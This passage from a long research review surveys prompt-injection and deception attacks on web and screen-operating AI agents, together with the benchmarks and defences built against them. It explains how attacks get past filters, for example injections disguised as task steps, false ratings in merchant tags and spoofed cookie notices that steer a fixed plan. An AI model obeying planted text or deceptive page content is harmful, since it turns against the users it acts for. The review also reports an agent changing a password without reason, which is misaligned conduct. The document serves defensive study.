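| CaMeL | Fixes the sequence of actions in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | Plans in advance but checks later changes | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL and ProtectAI had some of the lowest attack success rates of the defences here, but an agent with either of them did almost none of its user's work. PromptGuard2 shows why researchers should also measure utility under attack. It did not reduce the agent's utility when there was no attack, but when it detects an injection, it discards the tool's whole output, including information the agent needs. An attacker who failed to hijack the agent could still stop it from finishing its task.

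Meta SecAlign had the best balance, but attacks succeeded against it more than four times as often as they did in AgentDojo, where 1.9% succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing defences are far from ready for real use.

That conclusion is strongest for defences that depend on an early plan, which AgentDyn is designed to strain most. CaMeL's zeros may depend on the policies written for it as well as on its design. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark of defences, left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because someone would first have to write extensive policies for each group of tasks. Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise kept stopping. This removed a safeguard that a real product might have. They describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. AgentDyn is therefore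 better evidence about lost usefulness than about how secure a defence is.

The proportion of open-ended tasks also depends on who classifies them. *AutoDojo* counts 12 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as leaving the action open, 30 as leaving a parameter open (such as which item to buy), and 18 as fully specified. This doesn't necessarily contradict the benchmark's description, since an agent with a precise request can still run into an unexpected login page.

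Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, with five kinds of context-dependent task and matching attacks. None of the eight defences they tested combined high trustworthiness, high utility and a short delay. Among the defences that control the agent's actions, some used up to three times the usual computation, and some refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks.

### Results for current models

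Developers now publish injection test results for many of their models, and recent attack success rates are much lower than those in the older academic tests. However, the figures below measure different things.

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser tests | Single attempts, without safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser tests | Single attempts, with safeguards | 0.5% |
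| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | Success within 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | Success within 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average success of attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average success of attempts | 3.32% |
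| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average success of attempts | 2.94% |

The four results from Gray Swan, a security company, are comparable and show a real improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Gray Swan supplied the test, but Anthropic published the scores in its system card, which is The Decoder's source. The two browser results for Opus 4.8, which VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's May 2026 card, are also comparable. They show how much of a product's protection can come from the software around the model. Someone who builds an agent on the same model without those safeguards should expect a rate closer to the higher of the two.

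The three GPT-5.6 results come from one set of OpenAI tests in August 2026, described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In the same update, Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which came from a model OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses. Its failure rate on indirect attacks was about 75 times as high.

Opus 5's 2.0% and Sol's 3.77% can't be soundly compared, because the companies used different attacks and settings, and one figure is for 15 attempts while the other is an average over attempts. Earlier OpenAI results are even harder to compare with Anthropic's. VentureBeat notes that GPT-5.5's system card gives a robustness score, where higher is better, for attacks that OpenAI already knew.

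The Decoder also reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might meet, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level, because $(1-0.023)^{129} \approx 0.05$. Real attackers do not sample at random, so even this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Opus 4.8 had already recorded no successful attacks across 129 browser environments, with safeguards on and extended reasoning off.

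Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks usually come from the user, so this does not show how much the 3.77% rate for outside content has changed.

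Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Their system card has a section on prompt injection in agents, which Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers in its review of the card. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, so a rate for the bare model should apply to both. The 2.8% for Fable 5, an older model, cannot be used as the rate for either.

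### Deception without commands

The attacks in WASP, TRAP and AgentDyn all contain an instruction, and the developers' figures are for prompt injection. A low attack success rate on these tests is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would type a password into a copied login screen or believe a tag with a false 4.9 rating.

Few tests measure this kind of deception. According to *When Bots Take the Bait*, researchers have only "begun exploring" how deceptive page elements affect web agents. The review by Wang and colleagues can't show how much such work exists, because they searched for papers on prompt injection and attacks on agents but kept only those on prompt injection. The existing tests count different events, so their results can't be combined into a common rate. Zhang, Xie and colleagues counted agents that entered credentials, Schlichtkrull counted misleading documents that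 an agent passed on, and Kariyappa and colleagues counted orders that a guardrail approved.

Deception is also harder to measure than obedience. An agent that reads an ordinary forum thread will almost never send its user's files to a stranger, so if it does so after reading an injected command, the command is very probably the cause. But an agent might choose the wrong restaurant with no attack at all. To measure what a false rating adds, researchers need to run the same task with and without it and compare how often the bad outcome $B$ occurs:

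$$\Delta = P(B \mid \text{false claim}) - P(B \mid \text{no false claim}).$$

In Allouah and colleagues' shopping tests, GPT-4o often passed over the better-rated product even though nobody was trying to deceive it. Without a comparison run that has no attack, a test would count many such mistakes as successful attacks, so the correction for them can be large.

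## Defences that check what the agent takes in

Once an agent has accepted a false 4.9 rating, its later steps look sensible, so the best time to stop the attack is before the agent reads the tag. Several defences do this by using software to inspect web pages, emails and tool outputs and remove suspect material before the rest enters the agent's context. Some look for commands, while others check whether a source has the authority to make a claim, which also covers false information that contains no command.

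### Removing injected commands

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model to inspect data before the agent receives it. The model is prompted to say whether the data contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected words. Software then finds those words in the original and deletes them, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation because models do not always copy exactly. The agent receives the rest and can continue with its task.

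Researchers tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, the simulated office environment, with GPT-4.1 running the agent. They tried four styles of attack and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. Attackers succeeded in 54.5% of cases without a defence and in none when GPT-4.1 also acted as the inspector. The inspector wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean data. A model that often follows injections while running an agent can therefore still recognise them when its only job is to look for them.

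The inspector has to be a capable model. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters wrongly flagged 63% of the clean data as contaminated. When the researchers let it reason first, it missed 76% of the contaminated data instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind.

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a filter, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, that receives the user's request along with the data and outputs the data without the injection. They trained it on about 19,000 ordinary examples, using clean versions and versions with an unrelated instruction added.

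The filter needs the user's request because legitimate data also contains instructions. For example, the agent may need to read every item in an email that lists the week's to-dos. An early version that did not receive the request stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but only by deleting everything that looked like an instruction.

With the finished filter protecting GPT-4o in AgentDojo, the highest success rate among four attacks fell from 42.5% to 1.2%, and benign utility fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. With PromptArmor, the highest attack success rate was 2.5% and benign utility fell to 72.2%, but the researchers tested their own reconstruction of PromptArmor because its code was not public.

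Both filters fail against a strong adaptive attacker. Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor with an automated tool that generates new attack templates, and reported that 0.34% of attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues used the more powerful method from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which a frontier model with information about the defence repeatedly rewrites the attack. This attack succeeded 93% of the time against PromptArmor and 83% against DataFilter, compared with 100% against an undefended agent. Some of the injections that got past DataFilter were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task, which makes them hard to catch with a filter that judges text by its relevance to the task.

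### False alarms on real pages

AgentDojo is a simulation, and detectors make more mistakes on material from real websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses injections that a working browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. It keeps the injections unchanged but rewrites the surrounding pages to protect privacy. Of its 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 are built around these real injections. The pages in each pair differ only in whether the injection is present, so a detector cannot score well just by learning which topics attackers prefer.

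GPT-6 Astra, the general model with the best overall score on page text, wrongly flagged 14 to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only about 4% but, judging by its scores, missed roughly a fifth of the injections. Chen and colleagues also trained two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, to score each attacked page higher than its clean counterpart. The text detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages when it read page code and 7.4% when it read a simplified Markdown version. They had trained it on other pages from the same benchmark, which probably explains part of its lead over the general models.

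A false-alarm rate of 1.35% may still be too high for everyday browsing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found one injected prompt per 78,000 URLs. At that rate, a detector would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for every real injection on randomly chosen pages. The ratio will be lower on pages that attackers target more often, and also because the study's keyword search must have missed some prompts. Still, false alarms on this scale are a good reason to delete a suspect passage instead of blocking the whole page.

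Some models in the benchmark recognised injections when asked to look for them but followed the same injections while doing a task. The real injections succeeded on only a few per cent of tasks when replayed unchanged, but they succeeded 79% of the time on average once software had revised them in response to an agent's behaviour. A detector's score on injections collected from the web is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform against someone targeting a particular agent.

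### Checking whether a source may make a claim

PromptArmor and DataFilter look mainly for instructions, and the 4.9 tag contains none. Kariyappa and colleagues designed PIPES (Provenance-Informed, Prior-Enforced Screening) for this kind of attack, in which a source goes beyond its authority and gives the agent a false picture of its environment. A prior here is an expectation about what kind of information a part of a response should contain.

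PIPES first splits the tool's response into units. In a restaurant listing, these are fields such as the name, rating and tags. An ordinary program checks the fields that have a fixed format, such as numbers, and PIPES then treats them as trusted reference information. Only free text needs further assessment.

Each free-text field also needs a provenance label and a prior. The tags, for example, come from the merchant (provenance) and should describe the food (prior). Kariyappa and colleagues call these rules a contract and expect a tool's developers to publish one with it. Existing tools may lack contracts, so the researchers built them for their experiments from each tool's documentation, its response structure and up to ten harmless example values per field.

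A language model then compares each free-text field with its contract and the trusted fields. It gives field $i$ two marks, $p_i$ and $h_i$, and the field passes only if both are zero:

$$p_i = h_i = 0.$$

The first mark, $p_i$, is 1 if the field contains something that doesn't belong there, and the second, $h_i$, is 1 if the field contradicts a more trusted source. The 4.9 tag fails both checks, because platform ratings don't belong in a merchant's tags and the platform's own figure is 3.9. The merchant's honest tags remain, because coming from a low-ranking source is not a violation in itself.

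This works less well for emails, files and web pages, which can be about almost anything. For these, PIPES derives a narrower expectation from what the agent has done so far. If the agent has opened an inbox to fetch a login code from GitHub, the response should contain a code, and the code should come from GitHub. The units here are whole emails, each labelled with the sender that the email application authenticated. GitHub's message passes, while an attacker's email from another address can fail both checks.

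The operator decides whether the software removes a unit that fails the check, passes it on with a warning, blocks the whole response or asks a person. Kariyappa and colleagues tested only removal. They removed the whole unit even if only part of it broke the rules, because rewriting it could introduce unsupported content. An attacker who adds one bad sentence to a long document could therefore deprive the agent of the entire document.

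### PIPES compared with other defences

The experiment used two benchmarks with three splits each. VitaBench, designed to test ordinary performance, supplied tasks in delivery, in-store services and travel booking. AgentDyn supplied tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent's model, there were 195 attack instances, 135 from VitaBench and 60 from AgentDyn.

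The guardrail tests on delivery, in-store and travel tasks described earlier were part of this experiment. The attacker had the same ten attempts and the same view of the defence's reasoning throughout. For PIPES, it could also read the contract where there was one. It developed new attack text against each defence, so the results do not depend on whether old text worked against a new defence.

Kariyappa and colleagues compared PIPES with PromptArmor, with an action guardrail that reviews proposed tool calls, and with DRIFT, which removes injected text and checks the agent's plan and actions. All the defences used Gemma, including those protecting GPT-5.6 Luna. The table averages the six splits with equal weight.

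| Defence | Attack success, Gemma | Benign utility, Gemma | Attack success, Luna | Benign utility, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Action guardrail | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% | 76.2% |
| PromptArmor | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% | 83.6% |
| DRIFT | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 79.5% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 86.5% |

For Gemma, these rates correspond to 167 successful attacks without a defence and 4 with PIPES. The small rises in utility are probably due to chance, because each AgentDyn split has only 20 tasks and one extra completed task adds 5 percentage points.

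PIPES outperformed the action guardrail in a different way on each benchmark. On VitaBench, the guardrail approved many actions that followed from false information. On AgentDyn, it stopped nearly as many attacks on Gemma as PIPES did (2 of 60 attacks succeeded with the guardrail and 1 with PIPES), but it also stopped legitimate work, and average utility was 80%, compared with 100% for PIPES. PromptArmor left Gemma's utility on AgentDyn unchanged but let through 30% to 75% of the attacks, depending on the split.

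The choice of VitaBench cases favours PIPES. The researchers discarded any case in which an ordinary value allowed in the field could reasonably have led the agent to the attacker's action. To succeed, an attacker therefore had to write something that did not belong in the field, which is what PIPES checks for. This is a fair way to study provenance overreach, but it excludes lies about matters within a source's own authority. PIPES does not check whether a claim is true, so the 2.3% does not measure how often false information succeeds in general.

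PIPES also detected attacks more through violated expectations about content than through conflicts between sources. In structured fields, it flagged attacks almost entirely because the content did not belong there. In open-ended material, it more often found both unexpected content and a source conflict, and rarely a source conflict alone. Detection therefore depends heavily on the quality of the contracts, and a vague one would make attacks harder to detect.

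PIPES also depends on accurate provenance, which is hard to obtain on the web. In the experiments, a program divided web pages by markers in their code and left any text it did not recognise in one general unit. Iqbal found that browsers attribute many third-party elements to the site itself, which suggests that this method will often divide commercial pages incorrectly. Kariyappa and colleagues did not test attackers who control several parts of a response or who have compromised the tool or its provenance labels. An attacker like Preamble's, who can replace what the browser returns, might be able to forge both the claim and its apparent source.

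### Checking what the agent is about to click

An agent that works from screenshots can also misjudge where its click will land, a problem Liu and colleagues call the visual confused deputy. They propose a check that runs outside the agent and intercepts each click before it takes effect.

The check has two channels. The image channel cuts out the part of the screen around the click and compares it with reference pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. The text channel compares the agent's stated reasoning with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. In the basic design, the check blocks the click if the closest match in either channel is a restricted button or a dangerous action.

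The image and text channels detect different problems. A "Send" button looks the same whether the agent is sending a weekly report or stolen access keys. In 20 scenarios with neutral buttons like this, the image channel caught none of the dangerous clicks, while the text channel caught them all and blocked no safe ones. But the text channel can miss a dangerous click when the agent's reasoning is harmless. Zhang, Yu and Yang had found agents that correctly explained which field to fill in and then clicked on a pop-up, a mistake the image channel is more likely to catch.

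To measure this, Liu and colleagues took 260 real screenshots from 26 professional applications and simulated one correct click and three misplaced ones on each. The image channel alone caught 83.1% of the misplaced clicks. Allowing the text channel to add further blocks raised this to 87.4%. Either way, the check wrongly blocked 11.2% of correct clicks. If such errors were independent, it would interrupt about 70% of tasks that needed ten correct clicks:

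$$1-(1-0.112)^{10} \approx 0.70.$$

The check made the right decision in all eight scenarios on the security dashboard with the swapped buttons. In another 13 scenarios, based on the OS-Harm safety benchmark, it blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the seven was a real mismatch, in which the agent meant to press "Cancel" but was about to press "Install Now". The check blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous. It takes only about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre processor.

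Each workplace needs its own reference examples. The text comparison classified every harmless instruction in OS-Harm as harmful when its reference examples came from a different benchmark. The check also does not examine what the agent types, and it cannot detect a series of clicks that are harmless individually but harmful together.

The check only partly protects against altered screenshots. If compromised software gave it the same false picture as the agent, neither would detect the swapped button, so the check needs its own view of the real display. The copied WeChat login screen would probably pass too, because its button looks like a login button, which matches the agent's reasoning that it is logging in.

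### Hidden text, source ratings and web standards

*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin and colleagues, proposes broader measures, including scanners for hidden content, filters that assess a source before the agent reads it, and web standards for content intended for AI. The paper does not test any of them, and the evidence from other work is indirect.

A hidden-content scanner compares what a page contains with what it displays. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes one that runs in the browser and checks how the browser will style each piece of text on a page. The prototype looks mainly for transparent or very small text and does not yet calculate colour contrast. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes an earlier detector, PhantomLint, that looks for similar differences in both PDFs and web pages.

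Scanners that look for hidden text target a method that attackers and site owners currently use. About 70% of the prompts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* were in parts of a web response that browsers do not display, such as headers, HTML comments and metadata. Software could often remove those parts without analysing their wording. But honest sites also use undisplayed text, such as labels for screen readers, and these scanners do not catch instructions in comments that are visible on the page.

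Source filters would use a website's reputation. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) provides a dataset that such a filter could use. It scores 2,672 domains from 0 to 1, based on two lists of unreliable sites, each domain's age and popularity, how often fact-checkers have examined it, and Google's records of security threats. All the domains are in categories such as fake, unreliable or satirical, so a site's absence from the dataset is not evidence that it can be trusted. Loth and colleagues intended the scores for browser extensions that warn human readers and did not test them on agents.

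New domains are a particular weakness because they have no reputation yet (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026). An attacker can register one whenever an old one gets a bad score. The same paper, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, proposes judging a domain by the articles it publishes, much as fact-checkers do. Agents may struggle to make such judgements. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests agents on an artificial collection of websites, left out sites of medium credibility because models in pilot experiments had trouble telling them apart from better and worse ones.

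A filter can weigh sources instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. *MIRAGE* (2026), a method for writing long answers from retrieved documents, scores each claim mainly by how many independent sources support it. A claim with $n$ supporting sources gets $\log(1+n)$ added to its score, while the domain's trustworthiness can change the score by at most 0.35. The first source adds about 0.69 and the second about 0.41, so either outweighs the largest possible difference in domain trust. This limits the harm from a wrong reputation score, but it also gives an attacker a reason to plant the same claim on several apparently independent sites.

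Domain reputation has a more basic limit against the attacks described so far, because malicious content can come from a genuine site. The false rating reaches the agent from the delivery platform and a forum comment comes from the forum, so a filter that rates only the domain would let both through. PIPES assigns provenance within the response, so it can treat the merchant's tag as untrusted and keep the platform's rating.

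A web standard could let sites mark the material they intend for AI, but a malicious site could apply the same mark to its own instructions. Agents might not follow the standard either, since those based on language models do not consistently respect robots.txt, the file websites already use to tell automated visitors what they may access. A standard might still help separate legitimate requests from attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* counted roughly 4,000 prompts meant to protect a site's data and 3,000 meant to identify AI bots, and site owners might prefer a recognised way to do both.

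Preserving the structure that pages already have is better supported by evidence. The same study ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injected prompts. Models followed the injected prompts in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, and in 0.2 to 1.1% when the format preserved structural cues. This suggests that converting a page to plain text removes cues that help a model recognise an injection. However, most of the prompts came from a few crude templates, so a skilled attacker might succeed more often.

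## Defences that protect reasoning and limit action

Keeping a page's structure gives a model cues about which text came from outside. Developers can make hijacking less likely by strengthening those cues, either by marking outside text or by training the model to treat it differently. They can also assume that some hostile text will still mislead the model, and restrict what the agent can do when that happens. Some of these restrictions guarantee that a command on a web page cannot add a step to the agent's work, but none guarantees that the information the agent relies on is true.

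### Marking outside text and training the model

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes only the prompt. The harness marks outside text or encodes it in an unusual form so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Results depend on the model. In AgentDyn, spotlighting made GPT-4o somewhat harder to hijack. But in *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it in AgentDojo on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and attacks succeeded more often with spotlighting (41.8%) than without it (30.7%). Adaptive attackers do far better, as Nasr and colleagues showed with other defences that change the prompt.

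Training on an instruction hierarchy, a method from Wallace and colleagues (2024), changes the model's parameters instead. Developers show the model conflicting instructions from different sources and reward it for following the source with more authority. Newer models resist injections better, and training probably explains much of this, but it doesn't guarantee protection. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr's team got past a combination of the instruction hierarchy and a related training method, StruQ, with a 100% success rate.

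Marks and role labels are themselves tokens in the model's context, so an attacker can try to imitate them. Two newer architectures attach the distinction to each token's embedding, the list of numbers with which the token enters the model. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), by Wu and colleagues (2024), adds a learned vector $s_r$ for the token's role $r$. ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues (2026), applies a fixed rotation $R$ to the embeddings of data tokens and leaves instructions as they are:

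$$e_{\mathrm{ISE}} = e + s_r, \qquad e_{\mathrm{ASIDE}} = R\,e.$$

The surrounding software marks which tokens are data, so an attacker cannot change the mark by writing convincing text. But the model still has to learn to treat marked tokens as data, and role confusion shows how strongly a text's style can influence a model despite such signals. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count ISE among the defences that offer no firm guarantee, and the same reasoning applies to ASIDE.

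All these methods help a model identify a passage as data. The false 4.9 rating and the platform's true rating of 3.9 are both data, so marking them as such gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

### Planning before reading

Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023, a privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to operating systems, where programmers split a program so that the part exposed to outsiders has few powers.

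CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), builds on this pattern. Applied to the noodle errand, it would work as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that searches for noodle restaurants, keeps those with mild dishes, picks the highest rating and places the order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
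3. When the program needs something from free text, such as whether a dish is mild, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. It stores the answer in a variable that the planner does not read.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies, and stops the call if it breaks one.

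*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains that an injection reaching the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable and cannot pass instructions back to the planner. If the owner of Attacker Noodles uses the tags to tell the agent to buy there, the program has no step that would follow that instruction.

The false rating is harder to stop. If the program uses the quarantined model to extract each restaurant's rating, and the model takes 4.9 from the tag, the program will follow its plan and order from Attacker Noodles. A policy could block any order that depends on text written by a merchant. But the agent also needs merchants' tags to identify mild dishes, so the same policy would block honest orders or send them to the user for approval.

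A fixed plan also works poorly for some tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) gives the example of software engineering, where the agent has to look at the results of each attempt and revise its approach.

### Tracking labels and revising the plan

Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the agent decide step by step. Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label says whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label says who may read it. When the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the new data takes the stricter combination of their labels:

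$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

If either source is untrusted, the result is too. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document, and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a summary of both.

Software then checks each tool call against a policy. One policy allows an action with real consequences only if the agent chose it based on trusted data. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. Under the first policy, an agent that had read a single web page could do little afterwards, so Fides hides untrusted results in variables. This lets the agent forward an email, for example, without reading it. The agent can also open a variable, but its context then counts as untrusted and the policy restricts what it does next.

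In AgentDojo, an ordinary agent on GPT-4o carried out 152 injected tasks, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Fides carried out 21 when it hid untrusted text without checking policies, and none when it also checked them. The test was favourable to Fides in one respect, because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

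The guarantee covers only the flow of data, so the agent can still make bad decisions. An email could still cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary. In one run without any attack, the agent changed a user's password because a transaction was large. It had not read what the payment was for, but the change broke no policy.

DRIFT is more flexible than CaMeL, whose plan is fixed. Before the agent reads any outside data, a planner lists the minimum tool calls the task should need, with a checklist of the values each should contain. If a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist would reveal an attempt to book one from London to New York with the same tool. If the agent departs from the list, a validator approves calls that only read data. For calls that change data or contact someone, a language model checks whether they fit the user's request. A third component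 removes instructions from tool results if they conflict with the request, before the results enter the agent's memory.

Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The plan alone cut attack success in AgentDojo from 30.7% to 2.1%, but benign utility fell from 63.6% to 43.2%. Adding the validator restored most of the lost utility, bringing it to 58.5%, but attack success rose to 5.4%. The third component lowered attack success to 1.4% and utility to 57.3%.

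DRIFT's validator and filter are language models, so it lacks the firm guarantee of a system in which ordinary software makes the final check. Two kinds of adaptive attack raised the attack success rate only to about 2%. Later attacks by Kariyappa and colleagues, which target what the agent believes, got past DRIFT more often.

### Narrowing what comes back from untrusted text

Some tasks are impossible if the planner receives no information from outside. To fix a bug, for example, it needs the bug's location. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model send back whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a list that the developer wrote. None of these can contain a sentence written by an attacker. The researchers also cap the length of any list of answers, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message.

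Their shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. It then takes the median of each score across the reviews. A planted review can distort its own scores, but one review among many will barely move the median. Their scheduling agent receives proposed meeting times from a fixed list, so the other party can suggest an inconvenient hour but cannot ask the agent for the contents of the user's calendar.

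The bug-fixing agent gets file numbers, line numbers and a category of bug, but not the report itself. It therefore loses a lot of useful information, because users often explain in words what the software should have done. Jacob and colleagues also exclude misinformation from their threat model, so a false report could still send the agent to the wrong lines.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to web pages. Software replaces reviews, comments, advertisements and similar material with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can still see the layout and click trusted buttons. If it needs information from a masked passage, it sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer.

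In the noodle errand, the agent would see the platform's own rating and a placeholder in place of the merchant's tags. It could ask whether the dish is mild and receive only a yes or a no, so the 4.9 rating claimed in the tags would not reach it unless it asked what rating they gave. The merchant could still lie about how spicy the dish is.

Choosing between several untrusted items is a weak point. If an agent searches a list of software projects for the right one, an attacker can write a project description that makes the quarantined model classify it as a match. The agent then acts on the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates and treating more than one match as a warning.

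The guarantee also requires an honest site owner and correct labels for every part of the page. The researchers found that 15 to 30 handwritten rules per site were enough to label GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the page's structure alone, it missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, but missed 5.8% of the groups it was scored on at Booking.com and 8.5% at GitLab. An injection could get through a missed group. The guarantee does not cover a login page that an attacker built from scratch.

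### What these designs cost

The table gives results for four of the designs. The tests differ too much to rank all four, but CaMeL and DRIFT used the same test, so their results are comparable. The Fides utility figures are averages over AgentDojo's four settings.

| Design | Test and model | Benign utility without it | Benign utility with it | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
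|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 63.6% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 0% |
| DRIFT | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 63.6% | 57.3% | 30.7% | 1.4% |
| Fides | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84.3% | 50.0% | 152 cases | 0 cases |
| Type-directed separation | Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Type-directed separation | Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Type-directed separation | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

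The loss is largest when the task depends on what the agent reads. For example, many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. Fides blocks the payment because the file is untrusted, as its policy intends. CaMeL fails on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks for a similar reason.

Content masking preserved the agent's utility on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, where half the tasks needed untrusted text. The median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high as without masking. On a working copy of GitLab, the agent could not complete tasks that called for free text, such as saying what feature a user had requested. It could complete them once the researchers let the quarantined model return free text that the user had approved.

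A stronger planner also reduces the loss. Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. All these models are old, so the losses could be smaller with current ones, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

### False values and spoofed buttons inside a fixed plan

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a screen. A policy can refer to a tool's purpose when the tool has a clear one, such as sending email, but the same click might open a preview on one page and confirm a payment on another. The planner also cannot view the screen without being exposed to any malicious instructions on it.

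In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as closing a cookie notice if there is one. A quarantined vision model describes the screen and finds buttons, and the interpreter uses the vision model's answers to select a branch. The average plan has 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo. Roughly half the plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses.

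Performance depends on how many attempts the agent gets. On tasks chosen for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the design retained 57% of the model's performance with five attempts per task, but only 28% on the first attempt. On the OSWorld test suite, the small model UI-TARS scored 29.0% with the design and three attempts, compared with 24.4% without the design, but its first-attempt rate with the design works out to about 22%.

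The fixed branches stop an attacker from adding an action, but the attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The advertisement is a spoofed button in Imperva's sense, and the attack works without sending the planner a command.

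The researchers tried two checks. One compared the screenshot with the page code and caught ordinary banner advertisements but missed another type of banner. The other used a second model to confirm the click, but this model could not reliably distinguish false notices from real ones without also blocking normal work. Slight changes to an advertisement's pixels got past both checks. The tests left out the security policies of CaMeL and Fides because those policies need tools with a fixed meaning. The results therefore show what separating the two models achieves by itself.

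Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested branch steering on a larger scale, with 74 attack set-ups. Steering succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary screen agent and 87.8% of the time against the computer-use version of CaMeL, so its fixed plan gave almost no protection against this kind of attack.

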